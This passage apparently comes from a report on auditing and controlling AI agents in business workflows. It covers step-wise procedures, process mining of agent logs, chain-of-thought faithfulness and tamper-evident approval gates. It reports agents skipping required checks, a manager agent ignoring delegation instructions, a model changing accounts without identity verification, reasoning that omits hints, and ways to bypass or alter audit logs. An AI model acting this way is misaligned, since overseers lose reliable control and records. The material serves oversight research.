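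Step-by-step release almost eliminated ungrounded answers on this task, but its effect on grounded answers varied by model. Kimi K2.5's grounded answers rose from 37 to 54, so it was doing the checks and usually drawing the right conclusion from them. DeepSeek V3.2's went from 37 to 35, while its total fell from 73 to 35. Schabert and Peters describe the method as converting unaudited accuracy into audited accuracy, but DeepSeek lost its ungrounded answers without gaining grounded ones.

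### Results across the domains

The overall figures cover 12 of the 13 domains. The remaining one, video annotation, branches too widely for the adherence measure to work. Each cell gives the result with the whole procedure and then with single steps:

| Model | Adherence | Path consistency | Grounded success | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | 61.0% → 67.5% | 65.5% → 67.8% |
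| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | 78.6% → 79.0% | 81.7% → 79.2% |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | 84.8% → 82.0% | 86.9% → 82.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | 85.5% → 83.8% | 87.8% → 84.0% |

Ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of all trials to 0.2–0.3%. The problem was therefore much smaller in most domains than in business verification, and an average over many tasks would have hidden it.

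Ministral 3 8B was the only model with a clear gain in grounded success. When given the whole procedure at once, it could carry out individual steps but often lost track of the sequence, and in some domains it abandoned the procedure in most trials. The number of correct answers hardly changed. Most of the gain came from answers it would have got right anyway but now reached by the prescribed route.

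Schabert and Peters offer a reassuring explanation for the more capable models' loss of accuracy. Agents that used to give up on hard cases now attempt them properly, and these cases lower the average among adherent trials. This can't fully explain the result for GLM 5, whose accuracy in adherent trials fell from 92% to 83%. Even if it had failed all its additional adherent trials, its accuracy would have been about 86%, so it must also have failed some cases that it previously got right while following the procedure. Whether GLM 5 did worse overall, however, depends on the averaging method. Its grounded success falls by 2.9 percentage points when every trial counts equally, but rises by 0.8 points when every domain does.

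Predictability improved less than adherence. When classifying dangerous goods, GLM 5 used six sequences of tool calls if it was given the whole procedure, and only one if it was given single steps. But when classifying videos, Ministral 3 8B went from 44 sequences with the whole procedure to 85 with single steps. Only DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5 had gains in path consistency too large to attribute to chance. Mandl and colleagues summarise a study by Dhage with similarly mixed results. In that study, constraining an agent's path did not reliably make its runs repeatable until software also checked the agent's plan before the first tool call.

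### Where single steps do harm

The averages combine very large gains and losses. On traffic spoofing, a fraud-detection task, DeepSeek V3.2's grounded success rose from 9% to 68%, and the average gain across the four models was 39.8 points. On patient registration, the average rose 13.3 points, but almost all of that came from GLM 5, which went from 48% to 100%, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 got slightly worse. All four models did worse on video classification, where the average fell 21.6 points. It fell 14 points on the harder of two referral-bonus abuse tasks.

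The tasks with the largest losses were decision trees, where the right next step depends on what the last one found. Schabert and Peters think agents did badly because they could not look ahead. Their server also had no equivalent of a gateway. It released instructions in a fixed order whatever the tools returned, so the agent had to work out from each step's text whether it applied. Schabert and Peters suggest letting the server choose the branch, as a process engine would, but did not test this.

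Releasing a procedure one step at a time made trials 2.1 to 2.9 times as expensive, because each new step sends the whole conversation so far back to the model. For Kimi K2.5, the cost of a case rose from 2.1 to 4.4 cents and the time from 37 to 81 seconds. Caching, which lets a model reuse text it has already processed, would lower the cost.

Schabert and Peters recommend the small model with single steps as a cheap option, at about 1 cent a case. Per grounded answer, it costs roughly 3.5 times less than Kimi K2.5 with single steps, but only about 1.7 times less than Kimi K2.5 given the whole procedure. Its grounded success is also 18 points lower than that of Kimi K2.5 with the whole procedure, which matters because a wrong decision costs most businesses more than a cent or two.

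### A faulty procedure, followed faithfully

An agent that has only one step of a procedure cannot compare it with the others, so it will miss conflicts between steps that an agent with the whole procedure might notice. It will carry out a bad instruction in the same way every time.

In the customer-service domain, two late steps contained a decision tree for closing or escalating a complaint, which tested for escalation before testing whether the problem had been resolved. In pilot runs, agents working step by step scored 14 points lower than agents with the full text. The step records showed where the fault was, and another AI agent reordered the tests within 60 seconds, which cut the gap to 4 points. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the same fault would have appeared only as a wrong final answer, and somebody would have had to read hundreds of conversations to find it.

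That helps accountability, because a consistent error at a known step leads back to whoever wrote that step. But a one-minute repair also changes how every later complaint is handled, so it needs an approver just as much as the policy edits in CUGA FLO do.

Schabert and Peters excluded the warehouse domain from their main results. One of its tools should have reported whether a parcel's barcode matched the order, but it based its answer on whether the purchase order number was even, which contradicted the benchmark's own answers in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek V3.2 worked step by step, it followed the tool and got 45% of cases right. When it had the whole procedure, it got 57% because it ignored the tool and read the match directly from the case data. Schabert and Peters found the defect through the records of the step-by-step runs, while the higher score had concealed it.

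### How far the measurements go

Calling half of the expected tools is a low bar. An agent that checks a firm's registration and tax identity but never checks licences or sanctions would pass. The measure also doesn't cover the order of the calls, the details the agent entered or whether it used the results, so a sanctions check on the wrong company still counts.

If adherence instead requires every expected tool, the improvement from moving to single steps becomes a decline for two models, with GLM 5 falling from 87% to 84% and Kimi K2.5 from 89% to 83%. Some cases properly end early, though, and SOP-Bench does not list the tools that each case needs, so these data cannot show whether the agents wrongly skipped the missing calls. The "95 to 99%" result safely shows only that the agents did at least half of the prescribed work in nearly every case. Schabert and Peters say that the fall in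 ungrounded answers holds for Ministral 3 8B under every definition they tried, but depends on the definition for the other three models.

It is also unclear which part of the method helped, because the experiment does not separate the effects of giving agents shorter instructions, hiding later steps from them and adding some guidance at each step. Part of that guidance was to treat an empty reply from a tool as a success. This is harmless with simulated tools, but in a live system an empty reply from a sanctions database might mean that the service was down. The experiment likewise lacked the timeouts and request limits that are common in real systems.

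The comparison may also slightly favour single steps. Before the main runs, Schabert and Peters used step records to correct faulty procedures. They did no equivalent debugging for the other arm, and they tested on the same tasks they had used for debugging.

None of the four models was among the strongest of late 2026. The gain in adherence shrank as the models got better, from 19 points for the smallest to 4 for the most capable, and may be smaller still for stronger ones. Shortcuts did not become rarer in the same way. In business verification, 48% of Kimi K2.5's correct answers were ungrounded, as were 44% of Ministral 3 8B's, so a better model will not necessarily do the checks.

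### Writing the path as a program

In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) leave fewer decisions to the model. Developers at Alibaba write the procedure as an ordinary program that runs the tools and chooses which branch to follow. The program calls a language model only at set points, for jobs such as explaining the likely cause of a crash, and can check the format of the reply before using it.

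One of their two production systems diagnoses servers that have run out of memory. The diagnosis includes taking a snapshot of the memory, which briefly freezes the software, so the server should first stop receiving customers' requests. The program blocks the snapshot until that has happened. Before the company added this guard, about six incidents a quarter involved a snapshot of a server that was still in use, and afterwards none did. Like the checks in the banking simulations by Lim and colleagues, the guard applies to a single action, so it would protect the servers even if an agent chose all the other steps.

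The other system sorts crash reports from an Android app. If it cannot match a crash to a place in the source code, it passes the case to a person instead of letting the model guess which team is responsible. It issues a draft ticket only if it has found a recent code change that might have caused the crash. Qiu and colleagues credit these two rules with reducing mistaken tickets from about 30% to 8%. When either system fails, it stops at a named step, so an engineer knows where to start investigating.

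Speed improved as well. The memory system produces a reviewed draft in about 5 minutes, compared with 30 for manual work, and the crash system takes about 8 minutes instead of 4 hours. These rounded figures come from operation rather than controlled comparisons, and an engineer still reviews every draft. The crash system handles around 800 groups of reports a day. Qiu and colleagues describe one review that took 100 seconds, and at that pace reviewing 800 drafts would take engineers about 22 hours.

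They also ran a controlled test in which agents planned trips under many rules. Their system met all the requirements in 36% of cases, against 18% for the best rival. To check whether it did better only because it contained more rules, they added the same rules to the rivals' prompts. On 100 tasks, the rivals then scored at most 24.5, while their system scored 37.2. This supports the view that a rule is more reliable in code than in a prompt.

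The size of the advantage is uncertain because the published numbers are inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues count 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, yet report that only 54% of the plans satisfied all such rules, which means roughly 450 broke at least one. They also describe the scores of 24.5 and 37.2 as averages of the shares of rules satisfied, but both scores are far too low for that, given the shares reported in the main test.

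A program enforces only the rules written into it. Qiu and colleagues concentrated on commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and wrote less code for travellers' explicit requests, such as a budget. Their system violated those requests 336 times, compared with 265 for the best rival system.

Writing the programs takes less work than one might expect. The memory workflow has 332 lines and the crash workflow 290, and AI assistants helped to write the code. Of 53 workflows that the company tracked, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of dialogue between a person and an assistant. Most of the rest involved contradictory business rules or a kind of branching that the software did not yet support.

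A company that already has BPMN diagrams can build agents from them. Borman, Wandabwa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Generalist LLMs*, built a generator at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that turns diagrams into agents. Its agents scored 9 to 20 percentage points higher on exact tool use than agents that general coding assistants wrote from the same diagrams. But all ten test processes were fully determined by their inputs, and Borman and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed program could have run them without an agent.

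### Turning successful runs into fixed workflows

People can only write down a procedure they already know. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking that lets agents discover new ones. When a network fault matches no existing workflow, an agent investigates. It can read data freely but needs a person's approval to change anything. If the repair works, software extracts the sequence of tool calls and the conditions for each branch, and saves them as a template for the next fault of the same kind.

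The template can then lose its dependence on the model in two stages:

| Change | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Agent to hybrid, in which the steps are fixed and the model only interprets or classifies | At least 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same actions in at least 90% of runs, no recent human override |
| Hybrid to fixed code, with no model | At least 50 successful runs, at least 99% consistency in the model's classifications, tests passed without the model, human review of the code |

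If a workflow starts to fail, software moves it back automatically. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed workflow could no longer parse it. The system returned the workflow to the hybrid form, in which a model could interpret the new format, and promoted it again after a series of successful runs.

This scheme grants freedom for a kind of task based on its record, so a new model doesn't get more freedom just for being more capable. This suits an organisation that has to justify its choices, because it can point to the runs that preceded an increase in freedom.

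Over eight months, the share of cases that fixed workflows handled rose from zero to about 45%. Hybrids handled another 30% and agents the remaining 25%. The agents' cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, which implies that their total cost fell by about 40%. Malik also reports that fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary and that none affected customers. These figures come from one company, without a comparison group. The claim that safety improved at every promotion is based on the properties of fixed code, such as being checkable before it runs, rather than on counts of accidents.

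The thresholds are also fairly low. A workflow that fails one time in ten has about a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and one that fails one time in fifty has about a 36% chance of succeeding fifty times in a row. Malik accepts that the system can promote a workflow too early and relies on demotion and human review to correct this. Demotion works best when a failure is obvious, as it was after the firmware update. A workflow that makes the wrong repair without anyone noticing may stay promoted for a long time.

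The business-verification results show another reason why repetition is weak evidence. The promotion rules test whether the runs succeeded and resembled each other, and the acceptance tests come from the same successful runs, but neither compares the runs with a written procedure. If an agent reached the right result ten times while skipping a check, the workflow extracted from those runs would skip it too. The person reviewing the final code could catch the omission, but only with a separate list of the required steps.

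## Checking the event logs of AI agents in an ordering process

Microsoft's promotion rules lacked a comparison with a written procedure. Conformance checking could supply one if the agent's records can be read by process-mining software, which analyses business processes from their event logs. Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Agent Behavior Mining* at the software company SAP, using a simulated coffee shop run by four AI agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An Order Agent interprets the customer's request, an Inventory Agent manages the stock, a Barista Agent makes the drinks and a Customer Service Agent decides on refunds. In a workshop, 18 practitioners interacted with the agents for an hour, producing a log of 371 cases.

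### From a chat message to an event log

Monitoring tools for AI agents record model calls, errors and costs. Many are compatible with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing what software does. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for details such as the model and the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that its supplier charges for). These tools mostly help an engineer follow one run at a time. Process mining compares hundreds of runs, so a step must have the same name in every run.

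Vu and colleagues therefore translate the agents' records into the eXtensible Event Stream (XES), a standard format for event logs that process-mining tools widely support. Most of the OpenTelemetry details survive as extra columns. An order for an espresso begins like this:

| Time | Event type | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 09:28:38.479 | prompt | "Can I please have an espresso for Max" |
| 09:28:38.482 | agent_start | Order Agent |
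| 09:28:38.483 | call_llm | GPT-4.1, 372 tokens in, 27 out, 691 milliseconds |
| 09:28:39.178 | execute_tool | process_order, with the order and the customer's name, 3.7 seconds |

Other event types mark the end of an agent's work and a handover from one agent to another. All events in a conversation share a case number.

This log is more informative than the one for refund R-1042, which did not distinguish waiting time from working time. Here the model took 691 milliseconds to respond, and the tool call began 4 milliseconds later. A reviewer can also read the details the agent passed to the tool and check that it ordered an espresso. The format doesn't prevent later changes to the log, so protecting it requires separate safeguards.

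### Aligning a trace with the process model

Suppose the shop's process model prescribes five steps in a fixed order, named after tools in the study. In one order, the Barista Agent skips the estimate of the preparation time and later remakes the drink. Conformance-checking software lays the trace beside the model:

| Trace | Process model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| process_order | process_order | Match |
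| calculate_total | calculate_total | Match |
| check_inventory | check_inventory | Match |
| – | estimate_prep_time | Missing step |
| prepare_order | prepare_order | Match |
| remake_order_item | – | Extra step |

This pairing is called an alignment. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) defines the usual terms: a match is a synchronous move, a missing step is a model move, and an extra step is a log move. A model with branches permits many paths, so the software finds the optimal alignment by searching for the path that leaves the fewest missing and extra steps.

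Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, explain how to turn an alignment into a score called fitness:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the optimal alignment ÷ cost of the worst case)

If each missing or extra step counts as 1, the alignment above has a total of 2. In the worst case nothing matches, so all five events in the trace are extra and all five steps in the model are missing, for a total of 10. Fitness is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

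The fitness score can be misleading because an order scores higher if the agent never calculates the price than if it does so late. An order missing only the price calculation has four events, so its fitness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. If the agent instead calculates the price at the end, the software counts that step as missing from its proper place and extra where it occurred, and fitness is 0.8.

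An order with no preparation estimate also scores 0.89, although a customer would probably mind a wrong price more. The shop can correct this by assigning its own costs. If a missing price calculation has a cost of 5 and everything else has a cost of 1, an order without the calculation scores 0.62 and one without the estimate scores 0.92. Choosing these costs is a policy decision, like setting the $100 refund limit, and someone must be responsible for it too.

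A plain rule may work better than a score for a step that must never be missing. Rehse and colleagues describe software that derives rules from the process model, such as how often a step may occur or which step must follow another, and reports each violation. They note that few organisations use conformance checking, partly because it needs a process model that may not exist, and partly because it focuses on the order of steps and neglects data and staff.

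### What the agents skipped

Conformance checking of the coffee-shop log showed that the Order Agent had left out calculate_total and that, in one order, the Barista Agent had skipped estimate_prep_time and then made an unplanned call to remake_order_item. The workshop included deliberately induced failures, such as hallucinations and loops, so the log can't show how often agents would fail in a real shop.

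Similar orders also took different paths. In 13 cases the Barista Agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink, and in 4 it made the drink without an estimate. If these 17 orders otherwise followed the five-step model, their average fitness would be high, at 0.97, but only 76% of them would conform fully. *Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (2026) proposes the share of fully conforming traces as a simpler measure for software engineers. This share gives a manager a better idea than average fitness of how often the agents skip the estimate.

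AI agents can act differently from run to run even when given the same request. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, gave a team of agents the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, in 290 runs. The manager agent's instructions told it to delegate all calculations, but in most runs it used the calculation tools itself. Setting its list of tools to empty did not completely stop these calls, which ended only after the researchers also wrote stricter instructions.

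This result shows a risk in having process-mining software draw the process model automatically from the log. A map of those 290 runs would show the manager doing calculations as the normal path, so a company that used the map as its standard would count the runs in which the manager followed its instructions as deviations. The log may also miss rare paths. If agents take a path 1% of the time, a company needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

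Where no process model exists, the agent's instructions can partly replace it. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and then judge whether the agent broke them in a given trace. When they tested it on simulated customer service, Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect result in 58 traces but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them.

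Many of the violations were minor. Of the 723 that AgentPex found across all of Claude's traces, 449 involved writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator, for example when it correctly added $248 and $259. A skipped price calculation in the coffee shop could be equally harmless, and the missing event alone doesn't show whether the customer paid the wrong amount.

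OpenAI's o4-mini made a more serious error seven times, changing a customer's account without the required identity check. Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop paying attention if a tool reports such lapses alongside every small breach of style. The three models they tested are old by late-2026 standards, so these rates may not hold for current models.

The coffee-shop log also shows that the 371 cases used about 4.3 million tokens and cost $9.82, or 2.6 cents each. The Order, Inventory and Barista Agents used about a million tokens each and the Customer Service Agent used 604,000, but Vu and colleagues give the dollar cost only as a total. They suggest that such figures could help a company decide where to put human checks.

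Total token usage is a poor guide to which agent needs the closest supervision. The Order Agent passed 66 requests to the Customer Service Agent and 191 to the Inventory Agent. If these were the only handovers to the two agents, the Customer Service Agent used roughly 9,000 tokens per request and the Inventory Agent about 5,000. The Customer Service Agent also gives refunds, so it may need the closest supervision even though it used the fewest tokens in total.

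### What practitioners thought of the logs

After the simulation, the 18 practitioners spent half an hour exploring the log through dashboards and then answered a survey. In it, 78% chose the view of process variants, which shows the different paths that cases took, as among the most valuable insights, followed by agent performance at 50% and compliance at 44%. Overall, 83% reported at least a moderate gain in transparency, and 72% rated the insights helpful or very helpful.

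These answers measure how useful the dashboards seemed. Nobody in the workshop made a real governance decision, and Vu and colleagues did not test whether participants could find violations accurately. Eleven of the 18 participants had no experience with AI or were beginners. The researchers work for SAP, which sells process-mining software. They acknowledge most of these limits and describe the results as evidence that the analysis is feasible.

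The survey adds something to the 2025 interviews by Vu, Klievtsova and colleagues, in which 22 practitioners asked for audit logs without having worked with AI agents. Only 10 of them knew the term "agentic AI". One argued that an agent that replaces an employee needs the same rules the employee had. Others suggested starting agents on simple tasks and giving them more autonomy as trust grows. A log of variants could supply evidence for deciding when to do so, much as Malik's system uses a record of successful runs.

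Governance and compliance made up 25% of the barriers that workshop participants named, integration with existing tools another 25%, and lack of skills 20%. One consultant said that automatically feeding agents' records into standard tools would be key to adoption.

### Whether logged reasoning explains an action

One of the enterprise architects in the workshop wanted a generated paragraph explaining why the agents had reached their final result. The data model has a field for something similar, the reasoning text, called "chain of thought", that some models write before they answer. Vu and colleagues treat this text as a way to trace a decision back to the customer's request.

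The reasoning field is often empty. GPT-4.1 does not write separate reasoning text, so the coffee-shop study could not test this use of the log properly. Other models provide reasoning only with certain settings, or only as a summary. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that without this text, an analyst can see that an agent deviated but not why.

A completed reasoning field may not explain the action either. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor favours answer C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In earlier work at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.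 A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

A company also has to choose which text to keep. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the models' reasoning with their visible answers in 10,506 cases where the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the text mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
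| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A log that kept only the agent's replies would therefore have contained no record of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. The figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords such as "professor", a method that can miss paraphrases. Some of the models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. In the other experiment, the overall rate also depended on how cases were classified, with three methods giving rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same cases.

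Business requests seldom contain planted hints, so tests on ordinary questions are closer to normal use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always said that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina, and reasoned correctly from the hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these it argued that the comparison made no sense for places so far apart.

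Such contradictions affected 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o-mini, the worst of the 15 models, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for reasoning text. With the largest allowance, its rate was slightly higher. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only a quarter of the hints, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on the other. Arcuschin and colleagues add that some contradictions may arise because a change of wording leads the model to recall different facts, rather than because it justifies an answer it has already chosen.

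There is less evidence from agents. In one example from *Project Ariadne* (2026), researchers forced an agent to accept a premise that denied human-caused climate change, and its final answer hardly changed, so the stated reasoning evidently did not determine the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They argue that stated reasoning does not meet this standard without further verification. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning nevertheless depend on it for their central claims.

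*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because an incomplete account is not necessarily false. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR asks whether the reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor a model, and its experiments suggest that it might.

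Suppose a customer threatens to post a bad review and the Customer Service Agent grants a refund. If the agent's reasoning mentions the threat, the reviewer has good reason to investigate whether it influenced the refund, but the reviewer can't conclude that the threat had no effect if the reasoning mentions only the refund policy. A better test is to run the case many times with and without the threat and compare the results, which is possible only if the log preserves the instructions, the model version and the tools' replies. Methods that examine a model's internal workings, such as the one that Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, need access that a company renting a model usually lacks.

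The reviewer can also check whether the refund was justified, regardless of what prompted it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the information that influenced an agent from the evidence that supports its conclusion. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a refund without justifying it. If the order data show that the drink was 40 minutes late and the policy allows refunds after 30, the refund was correct even if the agent granted it because of the threat. The reviewer can establish this without knowing how the model reached its decision, although the agent's susceptibility to threats would still need fixing.

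### Cases, events and prompts

Before checking the logs, someone has to decide what counts as one case. In the coffee shop, a case is a conversation. If a customer orders a latte and then complains about yesterday's espresso in the same chat, both go into one trace, and aligning it with the ordering model would show the refund steps as extra. If the customer opens a new chat to complain about the latte, the order and its refund become separate cases. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet split or join cases when the topic changes.

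Object-centric logs, which link an event to several things at once, such as an order, an item and a shipment, could help with matching records, but Vu and colleagues kept to XES because it is already a formal standard with wide support. Matching is even harder when parts of a case are in different companies' systems.

Another choice is how much activity to record as one event. In the coffee-shop log, each call to the model is one event, however much reasoning it contains. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) treats individual reasoning steps, such as "Formulate Strategy", as events. The level of detail also changes the fitness scores. If the shop added ten routine steps that every order completes correctly, the fitness of an order without a price calculation would rise from 0.89 to 0.97, although the agent had made the same mistake.

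Messages don't correspond one-to-one with actions either. In an example from *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026), an agent tells a customer that a product is available in blue and asks whether to change the order. This single message contains two actions, and the question may matter a great deal to a reviewer who wants to know whether the customer agreed. Several tool calls can also make up a single action, such as gathering a customer's records.

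Li and colleagues had a language model label the actions in 32 customer-service traces twice, in separate sessions. The two sets of labels overlapped by 98%, or by 80% when the sessions also had to cite the same supporting events. Even the 98% overlap shows only that the labelling is repeatable. When the researchers replaced all 24 labels with a single one, the overlap rose to almost 99%, although that label carried no information. They had no human labels for comparison, so they could not measure how many of the model's labels were correct.

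When an agent chooses its own steps, its prompt serves much of the purpose that a process model serves elsewhere, and Vu and colleagues argue that companies should specify prompts and track their versions as carefully as they do process models. The espresso log records the exact version of GPT-4.1 but not the version of the Order Agent's instructions. If someone removed the preparation estimate from the Barista Agent's prompt, a check against the old process model would report every later order as a deviation, while a check against an updated model would find an extra step in every earlier one. The log should therefore record the prompt version for each case, just as CUGA FLO's records should include the policy version.

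## An approval gate that writes signed records of each action

Conformance checking can reveal that an agent skipped an approval, but only after the refund has gone out and only if nobody has edited the log. A gate between the agent and its tools can address both problems by stopping a call before it runs and writing a record that is hard to alter without detection. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that this is practical, using a gate called Aegis as their example. Its design comes from Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*.

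### How Aegis handles a tool call

Aegis consists of a small library inside the agent's program and a separate server, the gateway. When the model's output names a tool, the library intercepts the call, sends its details to the gateway and suspends the agent. The gateway extracts every piece of text from the call, compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks, and checks the call against the company's policies. It then gives one of three answers:

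- **Allow:** the risk is low or medium, and the tool runs.
- **Block:** the call violates a policy, and the tool does not run.
- **Pending:** the risk is high, and a person must decide.

While a call is pending, the agent can't use other tools and the model generates nothing further. A reviewer sees the tool's name, the full details of the call and the reasons for the warning, then selects Allow or Block. The library checks for an answer every two seconds and stops after five minutes. According to the project's AEGIS documentation, the gate then blocks the call. Ortiz took almost three hours to approve refund R-1042, so the shop would need a much longer limit. The gate also doesn't make reviewers read what they approve. Claim reviews at the American insurer Cigna raise the same problem on a far larger scale.

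The patterns detect dangerous text but would miss a bad business decision such as a $180 refund, so the shop would have to add its own rule. Aegis policies, which are machine-readable restrictions on the details of a call, could cap refunds at $100. But in the simplified code that Yuan and colleagues publish, a policy violation blocks the call, and only a high risk rating sends it to a person. The shop would therefore have to give large refunds a high rating to get a supervisor's decision. A restriction on a single call also wouldn't catch an agent that split the $180 into two payments of $90.

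### How a hash chain exposes a change

Aegis links its records with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short code. The same text always produces the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces it too. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

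Aegis uses a function called SHA-256, whose codes are usually written as 64 characters. A toy function is easier to follow: multiply the previous hash by 31, add the refund amount, and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 7, three refunds give these hashes:

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Altered amount | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 277 | $60 | 277 |
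| 2 | $180 | 767 | $90 | 677 |
| 3 | $95 | 872 | $95 | 082 |

Suppose an employee changes the second amount to $90, so that the refund no longer seems to have needed approval. A reviewer who recalculates the second hash gets 677, but the log contains 767. If the employee replaces that hash as well, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because 872 was calculated using 767. To hide the change, the employee has to rewrite every hash from the altered entry onwards.

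A computer can recompute the hashes very quickly, even with SHA-256. The sequence 277, 677, 082 is a valid chain for the altered amounts, so a reviewer who has only the rewritten log will find nothing wrong with it.

Digital signatures make the rewriting harder. Creating a signature requires a private key, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Aegis signs each hash with a key that belongs to the agent, so an employee who can edit the database but doesn't have the key can't sign the new hashes. But whoever controls the key, including the shop itself, can still rewrite the log and sign it all again to mislead an auditor.

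Giving an outsider a copy of the log's last number protects against that. If the auditor received 872 on the evening of the refunds, a log that now ends in 082 must have changed. The last number is enough because it depends on all the earlier entries, and the shop can share it without revealing anything about its customers.

A hash protects only the information that goes into it. In the published Aegis code, it covers the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not the gate's decision or the reviewer's answer. If the working system does the same, someone could change "block" to "allow" in a stored record and every hash and signature would still pass. A later dispute is most likely to be about these missing fields, and adding them to the hash would be easy. Yuan and colleagues write that Aegis signs every record, but the project's documentation describes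 signing as optional, so a company that relies on the signatures should check that they are switched on.

### Events that never reach the chain

The chain cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. Aegis records only calls that pass through its library or one of the project's proxies (relay programs), and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the library does not protect against calls that bypass it. If an agent found a password for the payment system and used it to issue a refund directly, the chain would remain intact but would not include the refund. Sometimes there is no gate at all, as in the PocketOS database deletion of April 2026.

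Entries can also disappear from the end. If someone deletes the third refund from the example, the remaining hashes, 277 and 767, still form a valid chain. The latest entries can also be lost by accident when a database crashes before saving them.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured this risk in another gate, Oathpost, which is designed to return a decision only after storing it safely. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed and disconnected the systems that Oathpost depends on, and filled its storage. The software that sent the requests kept its own list of the decisions it received, and Shaw compared that list with the chain. In 70 runs, Oathpost returned 125,112 decisions, and all of them were in the chain.

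Shaw then weakened the system so that the database reported entries as saved before they were on disk. Over five runs with a database crash, the database lost its records of seven decisions that the client had already received, and every chain still passed its checks. A shop in that position could have paid $180 with no record of the decision to allow it, and its software would still have reported the log as intact.

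The opposite error also occurred. Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived more than two seconds after the request, by which time its standard client library would have stopped waiting. If the library refuses calls when it gets no answer, the chain will contain permissions for actions that never took place. An auditor who added up the permitted refunds would then overstate what the shop paid, so the auditor needs the payment system's records too.

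The company also has to decide whether an agent may act when the gate doesn't respond. Oathpost can block the call, or let it run and write a marker that it ran without a decision. By default it lets the call run, which may be reasonable for looking up an order but is hard to justify for sending money.

### Five conditions for a defensible audit

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. They argue that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

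Their definition of accountability leaves out the forum and the possible consequences that Bovens's definition requires. Under his definition, their main claim is too strong, because a court can hold a company to account despite poor records, for example by penalising it for not keeping better ones.

The framework is still useful as a list of what an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions, each of which answers a different question:

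| Condition | Auditor's question | What the auditor would need for a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The payment call, with its amount and order number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Earlier attempts, blocked calls, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every fact that the refund rules depend on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the payment tool back to the person who started the task |
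| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Protection against later changes |

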